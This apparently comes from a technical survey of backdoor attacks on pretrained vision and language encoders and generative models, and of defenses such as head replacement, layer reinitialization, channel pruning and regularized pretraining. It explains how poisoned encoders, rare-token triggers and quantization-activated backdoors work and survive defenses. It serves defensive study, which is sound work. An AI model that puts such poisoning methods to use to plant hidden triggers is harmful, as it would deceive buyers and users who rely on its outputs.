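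The trigger made images' features much more similar. Two ordinary images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, five standard deviations higher. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the backdoor as a change in the geometry of the features and not only in a classifier's decision boundaries. Carlini and Terzis also found that images with more similar features are more likely to get the same label. A head for a task without the target class would therefore plausibly also give many triggered images the same label, as with BadEncoder.

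### Why a trained head can do better than a zero-shot one

Carlini and Terzis compared zero-shot classification with linear probing, in which a new head was trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. Both methods were vulnerable in the same cases to a related attack that makes the model misclassify one particular image. With backdoors, however, a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable even when a linear head on the same encoder was not. Carlini and Terzis left explaining this difference to later research.

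This may be because training on poisoned captions moves triggered images toward the target class's captions, but not necessarily toward its pictures. Suppose clean stop signs have the features (1, 0, 0) and clean speed-limit signs (0, 1, 0), while the captions for the two classes have the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). A triggered stop sign has the features (0.5, 0, 1). Its dot product with the "stop" caption is 0.5 and with the "speed limit" caption 0.6, so the zero-shot classifier calls it a speed-limit sign. A linear head trained from zero on clean photographs doesn't learn to use the third feature, because that feature is zero in all of them. With the weights (−1, 1, 0), the head gives the triggered sign a score of −0.5 and labels it "stop".

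In this example, the trigger overlaps with the target class in the text encoder's features but has its own feature for photographs. BadEncoder instead matches triggered images to a picture of the target class, which would explain why it succeeded against CLIP more than 99% of the time with both kinds of head.

A buyer who can choose should therefore prefer a head trained on trusted photographs to a zero-shot one. The trained head doesn't rely on the supplier's text encoder, and using it may defeat a backdoor that came from poisoned captions. It doesn't protect against an attacker who deliberately matches image features.

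### Linear heads on newer encoders

Linear heads were still vulnerable in more recent tests. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted seven different backdoors, including BadEncoder, in DINO encoders. These encoders were vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and they had learned from unlabeled images. The researchers evaluated them with linear heads on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without further defense, the attack success rate averaged 99.18%, and only 0.60% of triggered images got the correct label.

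### Defenses that expect to train the whole network

A buyer might try combining a new head with another backdoor defense. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how such defenses work for a buyer who keeps the encoder and has the computing power to train only a small part of it. It also drops the assumption that the buyer's own data is clean, so the backdoor can be in the encoder, the data, or both.

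Many methods for finding poisoned training images rely on those images forming a separate group in the network's features. That often happens when the whole network trains on them, because it learns features for the trigger. A frozen encoder doesn't learn such features, so the poisoned images stay mixed with clean ones. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the encoder was clean and 20% of the images in the target class carried a BadNets trigger. A method that clusters activations found 72% of the poisoned images. They removed the images it flagged and trained a new head on the rest, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 92% without any defense. Another method reduced the rate to 59%, but found only half the poisoned images and removed 37% of the clean ones.

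Other defenses rely on a network learning a backdoor faster than the real task. They set aside the images whose loss falls fastest and train the network to forget them. With a pretrained encoder, the head learns clean images quickly too. On traffic signs, one such defense set aside 392 images, none of which were poisoned. Accuracy fell from 78% to 47%, and the attack still succeeded 65% of the time.

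A third approach removes suspicious channels, the filters that make up a convolutional layer, without data. It calculates an upper limit on how much each channel's output can change and removes the channels with the highest limits. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on BadNets images, channels with high limits tended to respond more to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found no such link in an encoder backdoored with DRUPE, a later attack that makes triggered features harder to tell from clean ones. No setting of the pruning method gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate.

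### Selecting trusted images and trusted channels

Zhang and colleagues' own method, T-Core, identifies parts that are probably clean instead of parts that are probably poisoned. It first selects images from each class. An image qualifies if it belongs to the largest group in its class at each of several layers and its nearest neighbors stay much the same from layer to layer. The first rule assumes that most images in a class are clean. T-Core keeps the best 1% of each class. In 212 of 225 tests with different attacks, datasets and poisoning rates, none of the selected images were poisoned.

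T-Core then enlarges this set. It trains the head on the remaining data with the given labels and, at the same time, on the selected images with deliberately wrong labels. This disrupts what the head has learned about clean images but has less effect on its response to a trigger. Clean images therefore have the highest losses, and T-Core adds the highest-loss images to the trusted set until it contains 10% of the data.

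T-Core then uses the trusted images to sort the encoder's channels. It first makes the network worse at the buyer's task by changing only the normalization parameters, which rescale and shift each channel's output and make up less than 1% of the encoder. It then gives each channel a multiplier between 0 and 1 and adjusts the multipliers to recover accuracy on the trusted images. About 90% of the channels keep a high multiplier and count as trusted. T-Core reinitializes the others and trains them together with a new head, while gradually adding more of the buyer's data to the trusted set.

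Like Lin and colleagues' method, T-Core resets selected weights throughout the network, but the weights it resets are in the channels that contribute least to the buyer's task. A channel that both the backdoor and the task depend on would therefore keep its weights. This matters most for triggers that imitate the target class, because the backdoor may use some of the channels needed to recognize that class.

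Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and seven on the buyer's data, and report that none of 14 other defenses did as well. The comparison favors T-Core somewhat, because many of those defenses were designed for buyers who can train the whole network. The road agency trusts its photographs, so it could skip selecting images and start with the channels. It would still need to reset individual weights in the encoder, which a buyer can't do if its only access is through an online service.

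### Comparing the encoder with others

The Platonic Defense needs no access to the encoder's weights. Chen and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and correct its features while the classifier is in use. The method relies on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. If the suspect encoder represents a stop sign as a speed-limit sign and two clean encoders don't, the difference is evidence of manipulation.

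The method trains a network to give each set of features an energy, a score that is low when the suspect encoder's features fit those of the reference encoders. A high energy marks an image as suspicious. A second version repairs the features by moving them toward values that fit the references, and the buyer's head then classifies the repaired features. Training uses only clean images, and the buyer doesn't need to know the trigger.

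Chen and colleagues prove a result about the ideal energy. Let Zˢ be the suspect encoder's features and Zʳ the references' features. Then

average energy of mismatched features − average energy of matched features ≥ I(Zˢ; Zʳ),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one set of features reveals about the other. "Mismatched" here means that the suspect encoder's features come from a different image than the references' features. BadEncoder produces something close to this, because it gives a triggered stop sign the features of another picture. The result doesn't directly cover a trigger that adds a feature of its own and leaves the rest alone.

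With two reference encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the repair reduced the average success rate of the seven backdoors from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, 11 points below the 77.47% on clean images. On two backdoored CLIP encoders with zero-shot heads, the average success rate was 0%, but accuracy on triggered images reached only 54.80%.

The defense depends heavily on its reference encoders. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who could also compromise one or more of the four encoders. Compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack success rate from 0% to 25.7%, while compromising any one of the others left it at 0%. Compromising SigLIP2 and a second encoder raised the rate to between 46% and 78%, and compromising all four raised it to 100%.

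A buyer with two trusted encoders could build its classifier on one of them instead of the suspect encoder. The Platonic Defense makes more sense if the suspect encoder does something the references can't, such as handling an unusual kind of image. But the references may be a less reliable check on such images.

### Hiding parts of the image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an image for a trigger using only the image and the suspect encoder. The researchers observed that an active trigger almost completely determines an image's features, so covering other parts of the image changes them very little while the trigger is visible. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the features jump to those of an ordinary image. A clean image's features change gradually as more of it is covered.

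BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order until three-quarters are hidden, running the encoder on the image at every stage. It multiplies the average distance between the features from the first five stages by a constant s, then groups stages whose features lie within that distance of each other. If there is more than one group, it flags the image. A trigger that fits in a single patch has about a 2% chance of being covered in the first five steps.

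Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS outperformed earlier detectors on several types of encoder. However, it needs about 190 passes through the encoder for each image, which might be acceptable for sorting archived photographs but not for a camera in a moving car. The buyer also has to choose s. A low value flags more triggered images but also more clean ones, and a value that suits one encoder may not suit another. A distant sign that fills only a few patches might also cause a jump when those patches disappear.

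Unlike T-Core, BackdoorIDS leaves the backdoor in place. If the agency switches the check off to save time, or another department reuses the encoder without it, the trigger works again.

### Encoders inside vision-language models

Developers also reuse pretrained vision encoders in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Typically, a fairly small trained network called a connector converts the encoder's features into inputs for a language model, which writes the answer. In the notation h(g(x)), the connector and the language model together form h. Training the connector on clean images and text is therefore very similar to training a new head, although h may have billions of weights.

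Huang and colleagues describe BadVision, a backdoor for this arrangement. The attacker alters only the vision encoder and combines it with a clean language model, Vicuna-1.5. The backdoor then affects the complete model's captions and its answers to questions about images. A clean language model doesn't prevent this because it gets its information about the image from the encoder. If the encoder gives a stop sign the features of a speed-limit sign, a well-trained language model will describe a speed-limit sign.

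Connecting the encoder to a language model instead of a classifier makes choosing a target easier for the attacker in one way, because the attacker no longer has to guess which classes the buyer will use. A classifier for road signs has no label for trucks, but a language model can describe a truck, a road sign or almost anything else that its connector has learned to convey.

In another way, the attacker's task may be harder with a vision-language model. Many of these models receive a separate vector for each image patch, whereas Jia and colleagues' classifiers receive a single vector for the whole image. Matching that single vector to a reference picture's doesn't guarantee that the patch vectors match too. BadEncoder's success rates with classifiers therefore don't show how well the same encoder would mislead a vision-language model.

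Some developers also train the encoder together with the connector, which could weaken a backdoor that depends on frozen features. But Poison-then-Hide survived full fine-tuning in classifiers, so this isn't a reliable defense either. BackdoorIDS can still help because it examines only the encoder's output. Huang and colleagues included the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 in their tests.

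## BERT-type language encoders

Suppose the road agency also wants to sort drivers' messages into hazard reports and everything else. It would probably start with a pretrained text encoder such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, and train a head on messages its own staff had labeled. As with an image encoder, the supplier provides no head to discard. But buyers of text encoders normally train the encoder along with the new head, so the supplier can't assume that any layers will stay frozen.

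### The usual practice

BERT divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its word embedding layer stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of 30,522 tokens. Twelve Transformer layers then update each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. BERT puts a summary token at the start of every text, and the new head classifies the text from that token's final vector. A small layer called the pooler often processes this vector first.

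In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) trained all the weights for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, much as BERT's developers had. With a newly initialized head, this is the same as reinitializing the last layer and training all layers, a procedure that often left backdoors working in image classifiers.

The low learning rate keeps the pretrained weights near their starting values, which preserves both what the encoder has learned and anything the supplier has hidden in it. The embeddings of rare words change even less. If a token never appears in the trusted texts, its vector gets no gradient and stays as the supplier left it (again ignoring weight decay). A yellow square always has something in common with ordinary photographs, but the supplier of a text encoder can choose a trigger that never appears in the agency's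 messages.

### An attack designed for fine-tuning

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor needed the buyer to freeze the layers that contained it. Kurita and colleagues designed RIPPLe for a buyer who trains everything. Let L_P be the backdoor loss, which is low while the backdoor works, and L_FT the buyer's loss on clean data. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

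−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT.

If the product of the two gradients is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. RIPPLe searches for poisoned weights at which the two gradients don't conflict, so that learning the buyer's task weakens the backdoor only slightly.

A stronger version, RIPPLES, also gives the trigger words embeddings like those of words that suggest the target class, such as "great" for a positive film review. The trigger then resembles real evidence for the target class from the lowest layer up, so new upper layers would probably still respond to it.

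Kurita and colleagues added triggers to texts from other classes and measured the share that the network assigned to the target class. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, their RIPPLES attack reached 100%, compared with 4.2% for a clean encoder. It did so even when the attacker had only reviews from other websites. Accuracy on texts without triggers was at least 92.2%, less than a point below the clean encoder's. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf", but the names of five technology companies worked equally well, so a supplier could make a network classify any text that mentions a certain company as favorable.

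The attack was weaker on the Enron emails, where it made the model label 57.8% of spam as "not spam" even when the attacker had access to the buyer's data. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are so obvious that a trigger has trouble overriding them.

A higher learning rate also helped the buyer. With a rate of 0.00005 and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on SST-2 fell to between 50% and 63%, but the clean encoder also lost two points of accuracy under these settings.

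### A fixed vector for every triggered text

RIPPLe requires the supplier to know roughly what the buyer will use the encoder for. Zhang and colleagues, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, removed that requirement with an attack called NeuBA. They continued BERT's pretraining on ordinary books until each of six rare symbols produced its own fixed output vector v, whatever the rest of the text contained:

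g(T(x)) = v for every text x.

This differs from both the separate trigger feature and the imitation of a target class. In the three-feature example, a fresh head still recognized the triggered stop sign because the evidence for "stop" outweighed a small random weight. A NeuBA trigger would erase that evidence by turning every input into (0, 0, 5). A head with the weights (−1, 1, 0.01) would then give a score of 0.05 and choose class B. If the third weight had started at −0.01, the head would give a score of −0.05 and choose class A.

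The random new head therefore determines which label each trigger produces. Shrinking the third weight doesn't change the label, since only the weight's sign matters when the head has no bias. A second trigger with the vector (0, 0, −5) would always produce the opposite label, so an attacker with both triggers could reach either class. Zhang and colleagues similarly gave their triggers vectors that lie far apart. If each of their six triggers had an independent and even chance of producing either label, all six would produce the same label in only 1 of 32 training runs.

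The supplier can't know these labels in advance, but they are easy to find once the agency's classifier is in use. Zhang and colleagues give the network a text that contains only the trigger and record the label it outputs. Anyone who can send the agency a message and see how the network classifies it could do the same.

Without a defense, NeuBA's most successful trigger for each label had a success rate of at least 91.9% on all three text tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that they take the best rate for each label across different random seeds, but they also give standard deviations over five training runs, so the figures are probably averages of the best rate in each run. The 93.0% for negative film reviews has a standard deviation of 13.7 points, which fits four runs near 100% and one near 66%.

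### Reinitializing BERT and VGG

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reinitializing upper layers would remove the backdoor. They compared it with fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then trains the network further. The table gives attack success rates in percent. OLID is a set of tweets labeled as toxic or not. The sign task uses two signs from GTSRB, and the other image tasks also have two classes.

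| Network and task | Label produced | No defense | Reinitialization | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | Positive | 100.0 | 58.0 | 8.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | Negative | 93.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| BERT, OLID | Toxic | 99.9 | 26.6 | 9.3 |
| BERT, OLID | Not toxic | 91.9 | 75.9 | 44.6 |
| BERT, Enron | Spam | 99.2 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| BERT, Enron | Not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| VGG, waste | Recyclable | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.1 |
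| VGG, waste | Organic | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.0 |
| VGG, cats and dogs | Cat | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| VGG, cats and dogs | Dog | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.2 |
| VGG, traffic signs | Give way | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| VGG, traffic signs | Keep right | 100.0 | 97.8 | 42.0 |

Reinitialization hardly affected BERT's performance on clean texts. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 93.2%. On the other two tasks, the F1 score, which suits classes of unequal size, changed by half a point or less.

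These rates include some errors that even a clean network makes. Another attack in the same paper gives a rough baseline, because it leaves the encoder clean and only searches for misleading words. It reached 6.3% for negative reviews and 1.1% for "not spam", so reinitialization reduced NeuBA almost to the level of a clean encoder for those two labels. For "not toxic", NeuBA still reached 75.9% after reinitialization, compared with a baseline of 30.4%, so a toxic tweet with the right symbol would still usually get past the filter.

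These BERT results come from reinitializing only the pooler, which has about 590,000 weights, roughly half a percent of BERT's 110 million. All twelve Transformer layers kept the supplier's values. According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues also tried reinitializing the last Transformer layer, with and without the pooler, but reported only the pooler results because that version worked best. A buyer couldn't have chosen among the three versions this way, because finding out which works best requires knowing the triggers.

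For VGG, the figures come from reinitializing only the last layer. Zhang and colleagues found that reinitializing higher layers couldn't stop the attack and that replacing more of them reduced clean accuracy.

### Whether BERT stores the backdoor near the top

Zhang and colleagues infer from these results that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers and VGG does not. Their appendix includes a reason to doubt this. Reinitializing both the pooler and the last Transformer layer worked less well than reinitializing only the pooler. If the backdoor were concentrated at the top, the larger reset should have removed at least as much of it, since it discards everything the smaller one does.

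The remaining success rates could have a different explanation. In every text task, one label was much easier for the attacker to produce than the other after reinitialization. The random new pooler may have made the six output vectors more alike, so that most of the triggers pushed texts toward the same label. The attacker would then have lost much of the ability to choose the label, although the encoder still responded to the triggers.

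Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, provide more direct evidence of where the backdoor is located. Each of BERT's twelve Transformer layers contains an intermediate layer of 3,072 neurons. They set all the weights of this intermediate layer to zero in the last Transformer layer and then fine-tuned the network. On SST-2, the average success rate of the six NeuBA triggers fell only from 100% to 93%. Removing the least active third of these neurons across all twelve layers reduced it to 86%, and removing two-thirds reduced it to 42%. On their other two tasks, removing two-thirds brought the average below 6%. The backdoor therefore seems to depend on neurons in many layers, although this experiment left the pooler in place and doesn't rule out an important role for it.

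*UOR* (2023) presents another attack on pretrained language models and reports that reinitializing a layer didn't stop it. The paper suggests that earlier layers already tie each trigger to certain features, so new weights higher up change only which label the trigger produces. If the kept layers give every triggered text the same output, any new layers above them must give all those texts the same label.

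This argument might not fully apply to BERT, because its last layers receive a vector for every token. A trigger could overwrite the summary token's vector while the other vectors still encode the message, and a new Transformer layer could learn to extract the message from them. But Zhang and colleagues had less success with the last layer, which suggests that this doesn't happen reliably.

*Patronus* (2025) tested reinitialization more broadly, against NeuBA and two versions of POR, another attack that ties triggers to fixed vectors. The table shows average success rates over nine text tasks.

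| Encoder | No defense | After reinitialization |
|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 45.2% | 35.0% |
| POR, first version | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| POR, second version | 91.0% | 80.7% |

A clean encoder averaged 11.5% by the same measure. Average clean accuracy stayed near 86%, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have thought the replacement had gone well. On one task, NeuBA's success rate rose from 87.9% to 96.7%. NeuBA was also much weaker here before any defense than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so their favorable results for reinitialization may be partly because the attack is unusually easy to disturb.

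Resetting the upper layers can also weaken such backdoors in image encoders. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) reinitialized up to the last eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it to recognize cat and dog breeds. The backdoor remained highly successful until the reset reached the last four layers, which hold most of the network's weights. Accuracy meanwhile fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

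### A backdoor in the first layers

A supplier can also design a backdoor to survive changes to the upper layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observe that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. Ordinary poisoning measures its loss at the output, so it also acts mostly on the upper layers, where fine-tuning can undo it. Li and colleagues instead apply the loss to the summary token's vector after every layer. For a text containing the trigger, the summary vector from the first few layers is then already enough to make a classifier predict the target class.

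They tested the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times Kurita and colleagues' usual rate. On SST-2, 56.5% of triggered texts from the other class still received the target label. That share was 18.0% for RIPPLe without its special embeddings and 8.9% for a clean encoder. The stronger attack also reduced accuracy more, to 89.5%, compared with 92.5% for the clean encoder.

The advantage of layer-wise poisoning varied. On the Lingspam emails, RIPPLe succeeded slightly more often when the attacker had the buyer's data, at 85.2% against 81.2%. When the attacker had only the Enron emails, layer-wise poisoning succeeded 79.2% of the time and RIPPLe 36.2%. On IMDB reviews, which average 230 words, a layer-wise backdoor that Li and colleagues had prepared with SST-2 sentences succeeded only 15.0% of the time. Inserting ten triggers into each review raised this to 55.7%.

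Li and colleagues looked for the backdoor after fine-tuning by classifying texts from the summary vector at each layer. The lower layers still gave triggered texts the target label and classified clean texts correctly. The backdoor faded only in the top few layers. They also measured the distance between the summary vectors of triggered and clean texts. With RIPPLe, the vectors hardly differed in the lower layers, but with layer-wise poisoning they already differed in the first layers.

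These experiments tested fine-tuning, so they can only suggest what reinitialization would do. Resetting the top few layers would discard the layers where fine-tuning weakens the backdoor and keep those where the backdoor stays strong. The new layers would probably learn to rely on the summary vector they receive, because it predicts the label well on clean texts. For a triggered text, that vector indicates the target class. Resetting the top layers would therefore probably fail against this attack, and might leave the backdoor stronger than fine-tuning alone would. It should work better against RIPPLe without the special embeddings, since that backdoor sits higher in the network.

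### The effect on accuracy

Replacing more layers usually lowered the accuracy of image classifiers, but several of BERT's layers can be reinitialized without harm. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reinitialized different numbers of BERT's top layers before training on small datasets, which improved performance and made training converge faster. Resetting more layers helped up to a point, after which performance leveled off and could fall because the reset began to discard generally useful features. The paper's explanation for the improvement is that the top layers may be too specialized in predicting missing words, BERT's pretraining task.

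BERT also tolerates having individual layers reset. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reinitialized each of the twelve layers in turn and then fine-tuned the network on three tasks. Performance fell clearly only when the first layer was reset, and only on the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The paper suggests that neighboring layers may contain the same information or guide the reset layer's training.

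The road agency could therefore reset the pooler and a few top layers with little or no loss of accuracy, even with a modest number of labeled messages. It could probably reset one lower layer as well. But layer-wise poisoning trains every layer to respond to the trigger, so resetting one lower layer would leave others that still respond to it.

### Cleaning the encoder before fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues change weights throughout the encoder without discarding any layer. Their method, RECIPE, continues BERT's pretraining on clean text while penalizing the size of certain weights:

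loss = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖ + pretraining loss.

For BERT, the penalty covers the wide intermediate layers in all twelve Transformer layers, and the other weights stay frozen. It shrinks every weight it covers, but the pretraining loss counteracts this for weights needed to process ordinary text, and not for those that serve only the backdoor. Weight decay would eventually disable an unused connection in a linear head in a similar way, but this penalty is strong enough to work in a few passes over the data.

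Zhu and colleagues first checked that triggers activate neurons that clean texts do not. Triggered and clean texts activated largely the same neurons in a clean BERT, but the overlap was much smaller in a backdoored one. On SST-2, the NeuBA encoder had 2,065 neurons that only triggered texts activated, and RECIPE reduced this number to 1,535.

For each trigger, they count whichever label it produces most often, so a trigger that switches to another label still counts as a success. The strongest NeuBA trigger had an average success rate of 99.88% over three tasks before the treatment and 8.10% afterwards. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on SST-2 and less on the other tasks. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Against another attack, BadPre, further pretraining without the penalty left a success rate of 95% on SST-2, while the penalty without pretraining reduced accuracy from 92%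 to 83%.

RECIPE doesn't need labeled data or much text. The main experiments used 20,000 passages from books, but 1,000 worked almost as well, and so did passages from websites. The agency could use any text it trusted, then add its own head and fine-tune as usual. The method also worked when the supplier had trained the backdoor under the same penalty, with no trigger succeeding more than 17% of the time afterwards.

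It also worked on a VGG encoder with NeuBA, the kind of network on which reinitialization had failed. On the two traffic signs, the strongest trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 3.33%, and clean accuracy was 99.43%. For VGG, the researchers used 50,000 ImageNet images, considerably more data than the agency has.

*Patronus* reports less favorable results for BERT. Across the paper's nine tasks, RECIPE reduced the average success rate of the first version of POR from 90.3% to 22.6%. That is far lower than the 86.5% after reinitialization, but about twice the clean encoder's rate. On two of the tasks, the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

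### Backdoors in the word embeddings

The word embedding layer lies beneath all the Transformer layers, so a buyer who replaces upper layers always keeps it. A supplier can hide a whole backdoor in that layer. *MBTSAD* (2025) describes an existing attack that changes the embedding of a single word, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, argue that backdoors in text models depend heavily on the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. When they trained BERT on poisoned data, these embeddings changed more than others, and the difference was about ten times as large when they trained only the embedding layer. Their defense finds tokens whose embeddings changed unusually much and replaces the most altered entries with those of the padding token, a meaningless token that BERT uses to fill empty space. It then fine-tunes the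 model on a little clean data.

On SST-2, reinitializing and retraining the upper layers reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 5.97% and of a fixed-sentence trigger from 100% to 5.50%. A trigger consisting of a certain grammatical structure was harder to remove and still succeeded 24.36% of the time.

These results don't prove that the backdoor is in the embeddings. Every word enters BERT through its embedding, so erasing that embedding hides the word from the layers above, wherever the backdoor is. When Jiang and colleagues instead replaced the suspicious embeddings with those from a clean pretrained model, the fixed trigger sentence still worked 99.88% of the time. The layers above must therefore have learned to respond to the sentence's ordinary embeddings, so a trusted embedding layer would not have protected the buyer from that backdoor.

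The agency can't use the method as Jiang and colleagues designed it, because finding the suspicious tokens requires the poisoned training data. It could take the cruder measure of treating any token that never occurs in the trusted messages as unknown. This would block rare symbols and odd strings of letters, and a supplier who chose more common triggers would risk fine-tuning removing their effect. Zhang and colleagues found that NeuBA was much weaker with triggers that appeared in the buyer's data, succeeding less than 20% of the time on average on Enron. The measure would also make the network ignore new words, such as the name of a street that no earlier message had mentioned.

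The filter wouldn't stop triggers made of everyday words. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of POR with phrases such as "in the morning", and the strongest phrase succeeded 98.03% of the time on SST-2. RECIPE reduced this to 23.57%, a weaker result than it achieved against single-word triggers.

### Searching the vocabulary

Triggers are easier to search for in text than in images. The agency can't test every possible sticker on a stop sign, but it can insert each of BERT's 30,522 tokens into a sample of messages and count how often the label changes. Kurita and colleagues tried this on backdoored networks and compared each word's effect with its frequency. On film reviews and toxic posts, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. On the Enron emails, where the attack was weaker, the triggers were harder to identify.

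The search tests the finished classifier, so it can reveal a single-word trigger in any layer, including those below the cut. To defeat it, Li and colleagues designed a trigger made of two tokens that have little effect separately. The pair succeeded 54.5% of the time on SST-2, nearly as often as their single-token triggers. BERT's vocabulary contains about 466 million token pairs, and the agency would have to test each one on several messages.

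## Generative language models

Suppose the road agency also wants a model that drafts replies to drivers. A generative language model such as Llama or Gemma writes one token at a time. A stack of Transformer layers, often called blocks, turns the text so far into a vector z. The output layer then gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability:

P(v) = exp(w_v · z) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · z).

This output layer is a linear head with one class per token. Meta's Llama3-8B has 32 blocks. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and its z has 4,096 entries, so its output layer has about 525 million weights, nearly five times as many as all of BERT.

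The buyer also has more to preserve. A sign classifier does one task, and the agency can measure its accuracy with its own photographs. A generator can summarize, translate, answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, and the agency paid for all of that. A few thousand labeled messages are enough to train a head with two outputs, but they can't restore the general knowledge of language lost when a block is reset.

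### Replacing only the output layer

There is less reason to expect a generative model's backdoor to sit in the head, because the harmful output consists of ordinary words. Suppose the name of a particular contractor makes the model tell drivers that a closed bridge is open. Just before the model writes "open", its blocks probably produce a vector similar to those that precede "open" in normal replies. A new output layer trained on clean text must turn such vectors into "open" for the model to use the word correctly. If the triggered vector does resemble the normal ones, the trigger imitates the target class and the backdoor survives.

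A supplier could instead have connected a separate trigger feature to "open" in the output layer. A new output layer would usually break that connection, as in the three-feature example. But the supplier doesn't need the connection when the blocks below can produce the ordinary vector for "open".

Some models, including Gemma-2B, use the same table of weights for the word embeddings and the output layer. Resetting the output layer would also erase the word embeddings unless the buyer first made a separate copy of the table. A buyer who wants to keep using the model to generate text would therefore have to replace blocks as well.

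### Generators with a new head

Many buyers don't need generated text, so they replace the output layer with a small head that takes the last token's vector as input, which makes the model a classifier. If the head has a single output, the model can serve as a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train another model to write better ones. Replacing this head is the same operation as replacing BERT's and has the same limits.

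Fully fine-tuning these large models is expensive, so buyers often use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. LoRA leaves all the supplier's weights in place, so it is closer to freezing the feature extractor than the word "fine-tuning" suggests.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA on RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, with NeuBA and POR backdoors. After tuning on clean data, the attacks succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on both tasks. Obliviate, a defense designed for this kind of tuning, reduced the success rate to 10.3% in one LoRA test but left it at 100% in another. RoBERTa isn't a generator, but a buyer who adapts a generator with LoRA also keeps the supplier's weights.

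*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrupted reward model that ranks a harmful response above a good one only when the prompt contains the trigger. A new reward head trained on trusted comparisons would make the same mistake if the kept layers gave the harmful response the features of a good one. A language model trained on the resulting scores would learn to give harmful responses to the trigger if its training prompts included it.

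### Where the backdoor sits

A buyer who wants to replace blocks has to decide how many. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, cite earlier studies that locate backdoors in large language models mainly in the intermediate layers. Their method searches for a boundary below which a defender can leave the weights unchanged. It assumes that the supplier fine-tuned a base model and that the defender has a clean copy of that base model.

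The researchers first plant backdoors of their own. For each of several attacks and datasets, they train one backdoored and one clean copy of the base model and subtract the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's. The average of these differences is a prototype p, a typical change that backdoor training makes. They then calculate w, the difference between the suspect model and the base model, and compare the two at each layer l:

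s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|.

This similarity stays fairly stable in the lowest layers and then jumps at the boundary layer. From there up, the method splits each weight change into independent components and shrinks the ones that most resemble the prototype.

On Llama3-8B, the boundary was layer 4 for a model trained to recognize emotions and layer 6 for one trained on film reviews. The attack was CBA, whose trigger has several parts that must appear together. Its success rate fell from 100% to 6.3% on the emotion model and 4.4% on the film-review model. When Chen and colleagues moved the boundary higher, clean accuracy improved but more of the backdoor survived. Layers 4 and 6 are near the bottom of the model's 32 layers, so most of the model lies above the boundary and needs treatment.

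They also measured which parts of a layer carry the backdoor. For CBA, the signal rose by 0.107 in the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, and by only 0.004 in the attention parts, which move information between tokens. For BadEdit, another attack, it rose by 1.653 in the feed-forward parts and 1.590 in the attention parts. Li and colleagues describe BadEdit as directly changing weights in a few feed-forward layers, so the nearly equal signal in the attention parts suggests that the measure responds to something besides the location of the backdoor.

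Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, studied a backdoor that needs no trigger in the prompt. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which rounds the weights W to nearby values Q(W). A supplier can choose weights so that the model behaves normally until the buyer rounds them. In one test on Gemma-2B, a keyword chosen by the attacker appeared in 0.07% of responses at full precision and 92.9% after 8-bit rounding. The defense moves the weights the opposite way before rounding:

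W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W).

With a suitable α, the keyword's rate after rounding returned to 0.07%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 39.3 to 38.2.

Yang and colleagues tested which layers matter by correcting only the first, middle or last six of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks. The attack success rate dropped sharply at an α of about 0.4 when they corrected the first or middle six, but fell gradually when they corrected the last six. They still suggest that attackers tend to put the harmful decision rule in the later layers, partly because raising α to 4 there gave the strongest suppression. But a correction ten times as large changes the weights far more, so this is weak evidence that the backdoor was concentrated there. The measurements better fit their broader conclusion that the effect is spread across the layers.

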